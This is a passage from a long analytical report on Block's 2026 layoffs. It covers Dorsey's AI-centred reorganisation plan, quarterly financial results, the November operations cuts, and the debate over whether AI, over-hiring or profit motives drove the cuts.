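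Accountability is also less clear than the three roles suggest. Dorsey says that a directly responsible individual owns each outcome and that people make the ethical and high-stakes decisions. Yet the essay describes the AI putting together a loan for a restaurant, and presents it as an advantage that "no product manager decided to build" the loan. If the loan proved unsuitable, a regulator would want to know who had approved it. Buzz's signed log could identify the agent that made the offer, but an agent can't be held accountable for it. Block would need to name a person responsible for each kind of automatic decision before the AI started making them.

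Halligan suggested on the podcast that the AI would make most of the decisions under Dorsey's plan. Both guests disagreed: Botha thought it would help people stay aligned, and Dorsey thought it would give them more context for their own judgement. But Dorsey also worried that people would increasingly "default to what these things are suggesting" instead of treating the suggestions as one input. A middle manager who knows a project well can sometimes see that a confident summary is wrong, and Block would have fewer such managers.

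Managers also train people. Dorsey expected player-coaches to do this better than traditional managers because they would teach by doing the work and would not also have to be strategists. That is reasonable if they have the time. A coach who spent half an hour a week with each of 18 people would need nine hours, which would probably fit alongside other work. With 77 people, it would take more than 38 hours and leave almost no time for building anything.

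Software can help a little. Goose users can save a successful series of steps as a "recipe" and share it with teammates, as Block's technology chief explained in Sequoia's *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*. A beginner can then repeat what an expert did, but may not learn why the expert did it that way.

Removing managers could also give Dorsey more power. He said on the podcast that his worst mistake at Block had been "delegating way too much", because separate chief executives for Square and Cash App had produced different cultures and standards. A model that lets him see everyone's work, with few people in between, would largely reverse that delegation. Employees might get quicker decisions, but fewer senior people would be able to correct him when he was wrong.

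### How far Block had got by December 2026

Dorsey and Botha wrote in March that Block was "in the early stages of this transition" and that parts of it would probably break before they worked. Dorsey said on the podcast that staff who had brought slides or documents to meetings two months earlier were already bringing working prototypes instead, which they could alter during the discussion.

Block has made visible progress on the customer side. Cash App's assistant, Moneybot, answers questions about a customer's money and suggests features, and Managerbot helps Square sellers with marketing and profit margins. On The a16z Show, Jennings said both could generate custom screens in real time, an early version of the features Dorsey wanted customers to create themselves. Payments Dive reported in August that more than a million accounts were using Moneybot each week. That is a respectable start,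 but it is small next to Cash App's roughly 60 million monthly users.

Buzz gave Block an internal place to keep the records the plan needs, although its code-hosting features were still early in July. Block has released much less evidence about the AI model that was supposed to read those records and coordinate the work. For example, Block has not shown that teams using the model resolve delays faster or need fewer meetings.

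Dorsey gave himself until the end of 2026 to cut Block's management layers from five to two or three. Block does not appear to have published a new count since the spring.

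## What happened to Block after the cuts?

Block kept growing after it cut two fifths of its staff, and it raised its 2026 forecast each time it reported quarterly results. But its net profit for the first nine months of the year fell 71%, mostly because of severance and legal costs. On 4 November it told another group of employees that it was cutting their jobs, although Dorsey had argued in February that one large cut was better than repeated rounds.

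The table gives the results for the three quarters. Adjusted earnings per share leave out nearly the same costs as adjusted operating income, and also leave out changes in the value of Block's bitcoin.

| Quarter of 2026 | Gross profit | Growth from a year earlier | Adjusted earnings per share | Reported earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.91 billion | 27% | $0.85 | –$0.52 |
| Second | about $3.17 billion | 25% | about $1.02 | $0.15 |
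| Third | $3.24 billion | 22% | $1.13 | $0.92 |

The first-quarter figures come from Block's May letter to shareholders, and the reported earnings for the second quarter come from dpa-AFX's *Block Inc. Q2 Profit Falls* (2026). The two approximate figures come from subtracting the other three quarters from Block's latest full-year forecast, as given by 品傳媒 and 24/7 Wall St. Only the last five weeks of the first quarter came after the announcement, so the second and third quarters are a better guide to how the smaller company performed.

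### Profit with and without the charges

In the first quarter, Block had a record adjusted operating income of $728 million but a reported operating loss of $172 million. Restructuring charges and legal contingencies account for $852 million of the $900 million difference, and the gradual write-off of assets from acquisitions accounts for most of the rest. A legal contingency is an expense a company records because it expects to lose or settle a case, even if it has not yet paid.

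The February job cut accounts for only part of this. Restructuring charges from the cut had reached $495 million by the end of September, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the entertainment news site Baller Alert that draws partly on Business Insider's reporting. 商傳媒 gives the same figure, which is near the top of the $450 million to $500 million Block had forecast. Even if Block recorded all of it in the first quarter, at least $357 million of that quarter's charges had other causes, presumably mostly legal cases.

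The third quarter had a similar gap between adjusted and reported operating income. Adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million, but 24/7 Wall St. reports that Block also had $435 million of contingencies, restructuring and other charges, mostly for legal matters. If write-offs from acquisitions continued at the first-quarter rate, reported operating income was roughly $440 million. Net profit was higher, at $566 million, only because Block's bitcoin gained $230 million in value over the quarter.

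Over the two quarters, Block excluded about $1.29 billion of such charges from its adjusted figures, and the job cut accounts for at most $495 million of that. Excluding severance is reasonable when estimating next year's earnings, but excluding legal costs is harder to defend because they keep recurring. Litigation and regulatory matters also made up most of the $203 million that Block excluded under the same heading in the last quarter of 2024.

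Over the first nine months of 2026, Block's adjusted earnings per share rose by about 74% from a year earlier, while its net profit fell from $1.19 billion to $345 million. About $210 million of that fall came from changes in bitcoin's price, which produced a gain in the same months of 2025 and a small loss in 2026.

The legal charges are poor evidence of whether the cuts weakened Block's compliance, because such cases usually concern things a company did years earlier.

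### Where the growth came from

Lending produced most of Block's growth before the cuts and continued to do so afterward. First-quarter gross profit rose $619 million from a year earlier, and $436 million of the increase, or 70%, came from Financial Solutions, the category that includes Cash App Borrow. Lending through Borrow rose 175% over the same period. Lending growth had slowed by the third quarter, but Block's consumer lending, including Afterpay, still rose 40% to $19 billion.

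Cash App gained few customers over the same period, going from 58 million monthly users in September 2025 to 60 million in September 2026. But it earned more from each one, making $16 of gross profit per user in the first quarter from loans, fast transfers and similar services, up from $10.

Lending can grow with few extra employees, since the same software can assess more applications and collect more repayments. The results therefore show that Block could run and expand its lending with fewer than 6,000 people, but they are much weaker evidence that AI had taken over the work of the people who left.

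Lending growth also brings losses, which gross profit leaves out. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that Block lost $601.7 million on payments, loans and instalment purchases in the third quarter, 65.6% more than a year earlier. These losses equalled 19% of gross profit, up from 14%. Gross profit grew 22%, or about 15% if these losses are subtracted in both years.

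The losses grew faster than the lending, which would normally be a warning sign, but part of the difference may come from a change in the mix of loans. Borrow has grown faster than Afterpay's older products, and new borrowers repay a little less reliably than established ones. Block told shareholders in May that it lost 3.16% of what it lent through Borrow to customers in their first six months, and 2.67% of what it lent to those who had used it for over a year. It said these rates were in line with its expectations. Losses had risen by 195% in the first quarter, and Block correctly forecast that their growth would slow during 2026.

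Ahuja told Reuters in November that repayment rates on Borrow were strong. Since the loans last only about three weeks, bad lending would show up quickly, so three quarters of results are a fairly good test of how Block's current customers repay, though not of how they would repay in a recession. Shaju and Srivastava note that the US economy grew in the third quarter at its fastest pace in a year. According to Ahuja's earlier figures, Block keeps about $2 of every $100 it lends through Borrow after recurring costs, so a rise of one percentage point in the loss rate would halve that margin.

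Square is probably a better test of the smaller company because lending matters less there. Its gross profit grew 9% in the first quarter and 14% in the third, but much of that acceleration after the cuts came from easier comparisons with 2025. A change that year in how Square processed payments, and a one-off payment it received, had been holding down its growth rate, and Block had said in May that growth would recover in the second half. The value of sales through Square grew 13% in the first quarter and about 14% in the third, so the underlying business hardly changed pace.

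Block also credited Square's growth to its investment in field sales staff, who visit shops and restaurants to sign them up. It enlarged that team in the first quarter, both in the United States and abroad. So in the same quarter that it announced more than 4,000 job cuts, Block was adding staff where it could see that each one brought in business. It was also signing up sellers through more than 140 outside sales organisations, whose employees are not included in Block's headcount.

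Block kept releasing products. In April it opened Cash App to children aged 6 to 12 under a parent's supervision, and in May it began showing customers the score it uses to decide whether they can borrow. It must have built much of this before February. Neighborhoods, a rewards programme that connects Cash App users with local Square sellers, grew mostly after the cuts, and Dorsey called it a key driver of Cash App's rise to 60 million users. It gained more sellers in April than in all the time before, though Block had just started enrolling them automatically.

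Block expects slower growth. It forecasts gross profit of $3.32 billion for the fourth quarter, up about 15% from a year earlier, and predicts 15% growth again for 2027. The slowdown is partly because Borrow was already growing very fast in late 2025, so growth is now measured against a higher base. The figures don't show whether the loss of staff also contributed, because a company's accounts don't record the products it failed to build.

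### Why product development spending fell so little

Although the cuts fell most heavily on engineers, product development spending in the third quarter was only 11%, or about $79 million, lower than a year earlier.

Block gave a partial explanation in its May letter. It said that product development spending, excluding severance, had fallen 9% in the first quarter because of lower personnel costs, and that higher software and cloud costs had offset some of the saving. The letter does not include the cost of the extra software and computing, or how much of it was for AI. First-quarter spending also included about two months of wages for people who then left, which explains some of the small fall in that quarter but cannot explain the third-quarter figure.

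Block expects the February cut to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert, or at least $200 million a quarter. If only half of that came from product development, spending there should have dropped by at least $100 million a quarter. Something therefore probably offset at least $20 million of those quarterly savings, and considerably more if engineers accounted for most of the total, as the depth of the cuts in development suggests.

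### How quickly the cut paid for itself

The forecast savings come to between $190,000 and $214,000 a year for each of about 4,200 jobs, which is plausible for a technology company once benefits and shares are included. The one-off cost was $495 million, or about $118,000 per job. Savings of $850 million a year, the middle of the forecast range, would cover that cost in seven months. Across the full range, it would take between six and a half and seven and a half months.

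The seven months start only when people leave the payroll. Ahuja had told investors to expect the full benefit in the second half of the year. If Block made half the normal savings in the second quarter and all of them from July, it would recover the cost in December 2026. About $110 million of the charge was the accounting cost of shares that vested early, so the cash cost was smaller.

This simple calculation makes the cut look better than it was in two ways. It leaves out what Block now spends on AI to get the same work done. If that came to an extra $200 million a year (an invented figure, since Block has not published one), the payback period would be about nine months. It also assumes that Block would otherwise have kept everyone, when its workforce had already shrunk by nearly 1,200 in 2025. If it had shrunk by the same number in 2026, Block would have made more than a quarter of the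 savings anyway. With either adjustment, the cut was still cheap for Block's shareholders, provided it did not drive away customers or slow the company's growth.

Block could afford the charge for the job cuts. In the first quarter it spent $636 million buying back its own shares, which was more than the entire charge.

The savings also account for a large part of the improvement in adjusted profit. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter was $443 million higher than a year earlier, and the forecast savings for one quarter would be $200 million to $225 million, about half of that increase. The rest came from higher gross profit, partly offset by larger loan losses and more spending in other areas. Adjusted marketing and sales costs, for example, rose 22% in the first quarter.

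At its Investor Day in November 2025, Block aimed for $4.6 billion of adjusted operating income in 2028 on gross profit of $15.8 billion. It now forecasts $4.58 billion for 2027 on gross profit of $14.52 billion. It would therefore almost reach its 2028 target a year early, with about 8% less gross profit than planned.

### Service and rehiring

Investors can see the savings in each quarter's results, but damage to service is harder to see from outside. Block's main evidence that quality held up is its falling rate of incidents after code changes, which covers software faults but not problems such as long waits for help with a locked account. Payment volume and user numbers kept rising, so sellers and Cash App users did not leave in large numbers. That is mildly reassuring, but a restaurant would replace its tills, loan system and payroll within seven months only if service declined seriously,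 so smaller problems could easily exist without affecting these totals.

Some of the layoffs were mistakes. By 19 March, at least four of the people laid off had returned, according to Miller (2026) in *Rehiring Amid Workforce Reductions*. Chane Rennie, who leads creative strategy, was back a week after announcing his layoff on LinkedIn. Andrew Harvard, a design engineer, had lost his job by accident. Miller attributes some of the returns largely to pressure from colleagues, citing Richard Hesse, the technical lead for Square Online and site operations, as an example.

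Four people are about 0.1% of those who lost their jobs, so this reversed very little of the cut. Dorsey had expected to correct some choices, but an accidental layoff is a different kind of error from misjudging how many designers a team needs. It suggests that three weeks of planning left too little time to check the list of names.

The returns are also limited, mixed evidence about morale. Employees who fought to get a colleague back evidently did not think the tools could easily replace that person, but at least four people were willing to return to a company that had just dismissed them.

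### The cuts of 4 November

On Tuesday 3 November, Block reported its third-quarter results and raised its forecasts again. On Wednesday, as its shares rose 15%, it told employees in several operations teams that it was eliminating their jobs. Business Insider, which had seen the internal message, reported this first, and Baller Alert gives the details.

The cuts affected the Customer Operations, Risk Operations, and Learning & Content Operations groups across Cash App and Square. Block told them there would be fewer jobs and that some of those who stayed would have new duties or new managers. In its message, the company mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so people could concentrate on more complex work, but it did not specifically mention AI. Some employees would leave with a separation package and others would enter consultation. Block declined to comment and did not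 disclose how many people were affected.

The missing number matters because sixty jobs would be about 1% of the company and could pass for a routine cut. Six hundred would be about 10%, a larger share than Block cut in either January 2024 or March 2025.

Employees in the United States would get at least seven weeks' severance plus a week for each year at Block. February's offer had started at 20 weeks. The difference in pay may be small, because people who signed a separation agreement in November could also receive 90 days' pay without working, bringing their minimum to almost 20 weeks. The February package may still have been better if its 20 weeks came on top of a paid notice period, as the April end dates in some of the layoff notices suggest. It also provided more health cover, six months compared with three. Both packages included $5,000 to help with the transition.

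The November cuts are hard to reconcile with Dorsey's February note, in which he called repeated cuts "destructive" to morale and trust. Block says it completed the February restructuring in the second quarter, so it cannot present the new round as the last part of that plan.

Dorsey argued for one large cut, but he did not strictly promise never to make another. Still, employees who accepted his argument had good reason to expect that the worst was over, and the November round came only eight months later. By his own account of what repeated cuts do, Block should expect to lose some trust, even if the round turns out to be small.

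That argument was always in tension with his other claim, that the tools were improving every week. A company that sizes its workforce to what its tools can do will keep having too many people as the tools improve, unless it also finds more work for its staff. Jennings had said that the February plan already allowed for some improvement over the following quarters. Either the tools had improved more than Block expected, or Block had left its operations teams larger in February than it thought they needed to be.

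The second explanation is at least consistent with the earlier cut, which fell most heavily on development. It also fits what Jennings said in the spring about AI taking over queues of cases, which are common in customer support and risk operations. However, he still wanted people involved in risk decisions.

Block cut Risk Operations just after reporting a 66% rise in losses. That may have been reasonable if the losses come mainly from the volume of loans that Block's software approves and the employees who left were handling individual cases after the event. But if those employees were the ones who noticed when the software was approving the wrong loans, the cuts could prove expensive. Block would probably find out within a few months because its loans are so short.

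## Was AI the real cause?

AI was probably a real cause of the February job cuts, but Block cut more jobs than its AI tools could replace at the time. It had been shrinking its workforce since before those tools worked well, and it had reason to want higher profits and a better share price. Most of the dispute is over how much each of these factors mattered.

### Four explanations

Dorsey told shareholders that AI tools were already doing the work. Block had used AI agents for longer than most companies, and it cut most deeply in engineering, where the tools were strongest. Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management accepted the claim. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, he called the cut "a public case study" and noted that some other large employers had played down the link between AI and their layoffs. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which researches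 the labour market, told Bloomberg that people who have used coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex "can see how smaller teams really can ship more" (*Jack Dorsey's 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing*, The Star, 2026). He was describing the tools in general and did not say that they had replaced 4,000 people at Block.

Dorsey also gave a somewhat different reason for the cuts. "I wanted to get ahead of it," he told analysts on the investor call, according to Banking Dive. In that case, Block cut jobs because of what it expected the tools to do soon. The argument for acting early is that a company that waits for proof will keep its old structure and use AI only to do the old jobs faster. Kristina McElheran, who teaches management at the University of Toronto Scarborough, told Bloomberg that a company sometimes has to do something "really big and irreversible" so that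 employees, customers and the market understand the new direction. In Fortune (2026), the leadership expert Stephen Miles praised Dorsey's belief that Block could be even better with fewer people.

Many critics thought Block simply employed too many people. Its staff grew from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022 (Small, 2026, *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’*). Gross profit per employee hardly rose in those years, although a software company can usually serve more customers without hiring in proportion. Zachary Gunn, an analyst at the investment bank Financial Technology Partners, told Bloomberg that the staff numbers were "more about the business being bloated for so long" than about AI. Jason Karsh, a former employee, called the cut "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume" (quoted in Tangermann, *Jack Dorsey Isn’t Telling the Real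 Story About Block’s AI Layoffs*).

The entrepreneur Marcelo Lima supported this view by pointing to Twitter, which Dorsey used to run. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that Elon Musk fired 80% of Twitter's staff within five months of taking over, before today's AI coding tools existed. Lima thinks the product got better, which is debatable, but Twitter did keep running. Since a company can survive a very deep cut without AI, Block's survival alone is not evidence that AI took over the work.

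The remaining explanation is that Block wanted higher profit margins and a better share price. Aaron Zamost, Square's former communications chief, wrote that some of the cuts read like "standard prioritization and cost management". Gizmodo reports that he also suspected Dorsey of wanting to prove his AI credentials. Analysts at William Blair, an investment bank, noted that Block's shares were valued on a par with those of PayPal, Fiserv and Global Payments, although its gross profit was growing about three times as fast. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* quotes them, along with analysts at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, who wrote that the cut "materially accelerates the margin expansion trajectory". If Block's leaders thought the company was undervalued, a much higher profit forecast was a quick way to get investors' attention.

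Executives also had personal reasons to want higher profits. In its *Proxy Statement* (2026), Block said it expected to introduce a yearly cash bonus for its top executives, based on gross profit and operating income. Dorsey takes a salary of $2.75 a year and no bonus, but as a co-founder with a large shareholding, he gains when the share price rises. Executives at most listed companies have similar incentives, yet few cut two fifths of their staff.

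Dan Dolev, an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho, told the Wall Street Journal that the "vast majority" of the cuts were probably not due to AI. His comment leaves open whether over-hiring or profit mattered more.

### Was it AI-washing?

Applied to layoffs, the term "AI-washing" means crediting AI for job cuts that a company made mainly for other reasons. The term is modelled on greenwashing, which means exaggerating a company's environmental record, and it originally referred to companies that exaggerated their use of AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission used it in that sense in March 2024, when it penalised two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI.

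The newer meaning of "AI washing" was common by the time of Block's announcement. LeadDev reports that the research firm Forrester uses the term for companies that attribute "financially motivated cuts" to AI, and that many former Block employees saw signs of it in Dorsey's announcement. AI Productivity's *Block Cuts 4,000 Jobs and Credits AI* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying there is "some AI washing" by companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

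The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* argues that Dorsey was "at least partially" AI-washing. It cites the headcount cap Block set in November 2023 and the duplicate teams it merged in 2024. The article also calls it careless to present AI, rather than over-hiring, as the main reason for the cuts when so many people were already anxious about their jobs.

The accusation that Dorsey used AI as a cover is about his motive, so it is wrong if he sincerely believed the tools could do the work, even if he overestimated them. There is some evidence that he was sincere. When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, he told staff that the aim was not to replace people with AI, so he did not attribute every round of cuts to it. The deep cuts among engineers also suggest that Block's leaders believed in the tools.

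A more modest but harder-to-answer criticism is that Dorsey presented too much of what he expected from AI as having already happened. He told shareholders that Block was "already seeing" a much smaller team do more and better work, but the company's evidence at the time covered engineers and wasn't enough to justify a 41% cut. He did have good reason to expect that the tools would soon do more.

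### Over-hiring and Dorsey's reply

Dorsey gave his fullest answer to the sceptics in a reply on X to Will Slaughter, who had written that Block was unwinding less than half of "an insane COVID overhiring binge". Slaughter's arithmetic is right for the February cut alone. Block added about 8,600 people between 2019 and 2022, and the 4,200 jobs cut in February equal 49% of that. The February and earlier cuts together reversed about three quarters of the increase, leaving Block with 6,000 people.

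According to VentureBeat, Dorsey replied, "yes we over-hired during covid." He blamed his mistake of building separate company structures for Square and Cash App, which he said Block had corrected in mid-2024. He said Slaughter was ignoring the complexity Block had taken on through lending, banking and buy-now-pay-later. He also wrote that gross profit per person had stayed at about $500,000 from 2019 until 2024, that Block was now targeting more than $2 million, and that the company was run better than most.

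Dorsey is right that some of the growth in staff came with new businesses, such as Afterpay, which Block bought in early 2022. His claim that Block had fixed the problem by mid-2024 is less convincing. After a company merges two engineering departments, it takes time to find out which jobs overlap. Block's staff fell by another 1,167 in 2025. It probably still had some duplicated work at the start of 2026, though much less than in 2023.

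### Gross profit per employee

Ahuja also cited gross profit per employee when Estrada raised the over-hiring argument. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the company grew to around 13,000 people. By 2025 it was about $1.0 million. Block's latest forecast for 2026 is $12.63 billion of gross profit, or about $2.1 million for each of 6,000 employees.

The rise up to 2025 supports Dorsey's claim that Block had already become more efficient. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so $500,000 in 2019 was worth around $630,000 in 2025. Block's 2025 figure was still about 60% higher than that.

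But lending accounts for much of the recent rise in gross profit per employee. Financial Solutions, the category that includes Cash App Borrow, brought in about $3.84 billion of gross profit in 2025, according to the quarterly figures in Block's February letter. Without that category, gross profit per employee rose from about $520,000 in 2024 to about $640,000 in 2025. So roughly half of the 2025 increase came from Financial Solutions, which can grow without many more employees.

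The jump to $2.1 million in gross profit per employee is very weak evidence of why Block cut the jobs. If Block had kept all 10,205 employees and earned the same gross profit, the 2026 figure would be about $1.24 million. The rest of the increase comes from dividing by fewer people, and it would be just as large if Block had chosen the 4,200 employees at random, provided gross profit held up. Subtracting payment and lending losses at their third-quarter 2026 rate of 19% of gross profit would leave about $1.7 million per employee.

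Comparing Block with similar companies is more useful for judging whether it was overstaffed. In 2024, Block's gross profit was $782,000 per employee. PayPal, with about 24,400 employees, earned about $14.7 billion after transaction costs and losses that year, or about $600,000 per employee. Adyen, a Dutch payments company with a reputation for hiring carefully, earned the equivalent of roughly $500,000 per employee in net revenue. PayPal's figure subtracts losses and Block's does not, but losses would have had to equal 23% of Block's gross profit to bring it down to PayPal's level. They equaled about 14% in the third quarter of 2025.

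By this measure Block was already leaner than either company before the February cut. The comparison is imperfect, because the three companies sell different things and use different numbers of contractors, and PayPal may have been overstaffed too. But the comparison makes it harder to believe that 4,200 people, two fifths of the company, were simply surplus at the end of 2025.

### What each explanation predicts

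The explanations lead to different expectations about when Block would cut, whom it would cut and what would happen next.

| Explanation | When Block would cut | Which jobs would go | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools already did the work | After measuring large enough gains | Jobs the tools had taken over | Steady output at once, with little extra work for those who stayed |
| Block expected the tools to do the work | Soon after a jump in what AI models could do | Jobs the tools seemed likely to take over | Extra work at first, then a large rise in output per person |
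| Block had too many people | Soon after merging duplicate teams | Duplicated or unimportant jobs, whether or not AI could do them | Steady total output, with fewer people producing it |
| Block wanted higher profits | After a fall in the share price or a missed target | Expensive jobs that bring in no immediate sales | Higher profits, whatever happened to the work |

The timing suggests that AI at least triggered the cut. In November 2025 Block told investors it planned to let its costs rise by about $1.1 billion in 2026. By then most of the over-hiring was at least three years old, and Block had begun merging duplicate teams in 2024, so neither explains why the plan changed so much over the next three months. The new AI models could explain it. Dorsey told Sequoia Capital that trying them over the December holidays led his team to rethink the company's size.

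However, Block's share price was also falling, and on 6 February it was 13% lower than at the start of January. Dorsey said the decision took less than three weeks, but he didn't say when those weeks began. If they ended with the announcement, they started around 5 February, about a month after the holidays and in the same week that the shares were down 13%. The falling share price could therefore have helped turn a discussion about AI into a decision to cut jobs.

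Ahuja described the cut as part of a two-year journey, which makes AI look less important. Two years earlier, Block was capping its workforce and starting to merge its teams. It was also starting work on goose, but Dorsey said AI tools were mostly good for prototypes and new software until December 2025. So for most of those two years, reorganisation probably did more than AI to reduce the number of people Block needed.

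Block's promise to reach 40 on the Rule of 40, which adds growth to profit margin, cannot explain a cut this large. Block would have scored about 39.9 with its February gross profit forecast and its lower November profit forecast. It needed only about $12 million more profit to reach 40, and a normal round of cuts would have added several times that amount. With the February profit forecast, the score was about 44. If profit was the main motive, Block's leaders wanted far more of it than they had promised.

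### The jobs Block cut and the jobs it added

The heavy cuts among engineers fit the AI explanations well, but they also fit the others. Square and Cash App had each employed their own engineers, so engineering was likely to have duplicated work. Product development was also Block's largest operating expense, so it was an obvious place to save money.

Zamost's examples are harder to reconcile with Dorsey's explanation. Former colleagues told him that Block had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles. An AI model can draft a policy briefing, but it can't meet a legislator or settle a dispute within the company. Block more likely decided that it wanted less of this work. Dorsey had said as much in general terms when he told shareholders that the company would concentrate on four things. Narrowing a company's work in this way removes jobs without automating them.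 But Zamost left Square in 2020, so his account is secondhand, and these teams were probably small. His examples show that AI did not replace everyone who left, but not how many of the 4,200 jobs were cut for other reasons.

Block may have cut some jobs because of AI even though AI could not do them. A company that plans to employ 6,000 people instead of 10,000 needs fewer recruiters, trainers and managers, whatever its reason for shrinking. This makes it difficult to tell which jobs were lost because of AI by checking whether AI now does them.

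Performance management explains even less of the total. Josh Bersin's *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026) argues that many companies use AI as an excuse to be stricter about performance. Block had been strict, but it was just finishing a round of performance reviews that reportedly put up to 10% of jobs at risk. It is unlikely to have found a further two fifths of its staff inadequate a few weeks later.

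Block kept hiring in some areas. Ahuja told investors that the company would keep investing in senior AI engineers, sales and marketing, and AI infrastructure, according to Banking Dive. Block also enlarged its field sales team in the same quarter as the cut. AI can't visit restaurants to sign them up, so those jobs would be expected to survive if AI was the reason for the cut. A company trying to raise its profits would also keep them, since each salesperson brings in measurable business. The hiring therefore does little to show whether AI or the pursuit of profit was behind the cut.

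Block's hiring of senior AI engineers suggests it wanted different skills as well as fewer people. It had just dismissed a machine learning engineer and a specialist who helped developers use goose. Those dismissals are hard to explain if Block cut only jobs that AI tools had taken over, but easier to explain if it was quickly redesigning the company around fewer people.

### What happened to the work

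If the tools had already been doing the work in February, employees should have been able to describe how. Bersin cites Business Insider interviews with seven employees, none of whom was clear about how Block's transformation would happen. Seven people are a small sample of thousands, and two of those laid off said that AI was doing a large part of their jobs. Ahuja's admission that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term is stronger evidence that the tools were not yet doing all of it.

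Block is known to have rehired only about four people by mid-March, which suggests that it could manage without most of those it dismissed. This doesn't show whether AI took over their work or Block had never needed it. Block could also have filled some gaps with contractors, who are not in its headcount.

The best evidence that AI mattered is that the total number of changes to Block's software appears to have risen by 25% to 48% between January and April, with far fewer engineers making them. A count of changes is an imperfect measure of useful work, but overstaffing alone would not explain such a large increase, because removing people who contributed little would have left total output about the same.

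By Block's own figures, the gain per engineer was too small to make up for the job cuts in February but more than large enough by April. This supports the view that Block cut jobs before its tools could make up for them. Dorsey's bet on engineering seems to have been a good one, but the later gain could not have been a reason for the February decision.

A survey of executives in the Harvard Business Review, cited in the Bloomberg article in The Star, found that companies that cited AI for layoffs were almost always acting on efficiency gains they expected but had not yet achieved. Block may be unusual mainly in how large its cut was and how soon the gains in engineering followed.

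### Did Block start from a target?

If Ahuja was right that no percentage target came from the top, that would count against the profit explanation, because a company that mainly wanted to save money would probably start with the amount it wanted to save. Dorsey's account agrees with hers, since he described the size of the new company as "roughly the number that we got to". Roelof Botha, the board's lead independent director, said parts of the plan changed during the three weeks as managers and directors commented on it.

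A company can set a target for gross profit per person without deciding what percentage of jobs to cut. Dividing Block's February forecast of $12.20 billion in gross profit by Dorsey's target of $2 million per person gives 6,100 people, which would mean a cut of 40%.

Either Block worked out how many people it needed and then noticed that this came to a round $2 million of gross profit per employee, or it started with the $2 million and looked for a way to run the company with the headcount that implied. The published figures fit both explanations. Botha gave gross profit per employee as an example of what a company like Block might try to maximise, so the board was at least familiar with the measure. A coincidence is quite possible, because executives like round numbers and often choose them to describe a plan they have already made.

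One of Dorsey's questions was partly financial, since it covered the people needed "to fulfill our commitments we've made to the Street", meaning Wall Street. Investors' expectations were therefore part of the calculation from the start, but they were a condition the smaller company had to meet, not the stated purpose of the cut.

### The letter and the filing

Block's 8-K did not give AI as the purpose of the cut. Critics could take its vaguer wording as a sign that Block was more careful about its reasons when it spoke to the regulator. However, much of Dorsey's shareholder letter is about a new way of operating with AI at its core, and the filing's phrase "operating model" could be a lawyer's summary of that idea. The phrase would fit a plan to remove duplicate teams equally well.

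The risk warning is more informative because Block referred in it to the "expected benefits" of AI tools, whereas Dorsey's letter described benefits the company was already seeing. The filing's wording is consistent with a company acting on future gains. But such warnings are about the future, so lawyers would probably mention expected benefits even if some had already arrived.

Neither the filing nor Dorsey's opening pages to shareholders mentions past over-hiring. He acknowledged it publicly only when critics raised it on X. He had no reason to include it if he believed Block had solved the problem in 2024, but if some of the 4,200 jobs were left over from the years of over-hiring, shareholders and staff got an incomplete explanation.

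### How the causes combine

There may be no exact percentage of the cut that was due to AI, because some jobs disappeared only when several causes combined. Suppose Square and Cash App each had six engineers working on refunds. After merging the teams, Block finds that ten people can do the work of twelve. AI tools then allow six to do it. Block could give the other four something new to build, but it wants higher profits and dismisses them. Two of the six jobs were lost to duplication. The other four were lost because of both the AI tools and Block's decision to use them to save money, so it would be wrong to attribute those losses to either one alone.

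A rough calculation for the whole company gives a similar mixture of causes. Block's workforce shrank by nearly 1,200 in 2025, and at that rate about 1,200 of the 4,200 jobs would have gone in 2026 anyway. The 40% gain Block had measured by February could account for roughly another 1,500, if engineers made up half of the staff. That leaves about 1,500 jobs, or more if the first two groups overlap. Block must have cut these because it expected better tools, decided to stop some of its work, passed work to other employees or wanted higher profits.

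The November cuts in operations add only a little evidence about the cause. Block's shares were rising at the time, so a weak share price did not prompt the cuts, but either better tools or remaining surplus staff could have.

Block has records that could settle much of this. Dorsey's note to the board would show what reasons he gave before he had to explain the cuts in public, and the first document to mention $2 million per employee would show whether that figure came before the headcount. A list of the jobs cut in each team, showing whether software, colleagues or contractors took over the work or the work stopped, would be even better evidence. Outsiders can watch the size of the workforce. If over-hiring was the main cause, the number of employees should settle near 6,000 now that the surplus has gone. If AI was the main cause, Block should keep needing fewer people for the same work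 as the tools improve, even in years when its shares are doing well.

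## Why did the cuts feed fears of mass job loss?

Block announced its cuts sixteen days after a widely shared essay warned that AI was about to upend most people's lives, and four days after a research firm published a scenario in which AI layoffs cause a severe slump. People who already feared mass job loss could now point to a real company as an example. The US economy has not followed the scenario so far. Unemployment fell from 4.4% in February to 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring was slow and companies blamed AI for far more job cuts than in earlier years.

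### The warnings of February 2026

Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company called OthersideAI, posted his essay on X on Tuesday 10 February. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the version Fortune reprinted the next day, compares the moment to February 2020, when few people took the new virus seriously and the world then changed within about three weeks. By Thursday morning X had counted 73 million views, though QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) calls X's count "not-always-reliable".

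The comparison makes a poor forecast because a virus spreads whether or not anyone wants it, while a company has to buy AI tools, learn to use them and decide what to do with its staff. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, agreed with Shumer that AI could do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but called his tone and the rest of his conclusions irresponsible.

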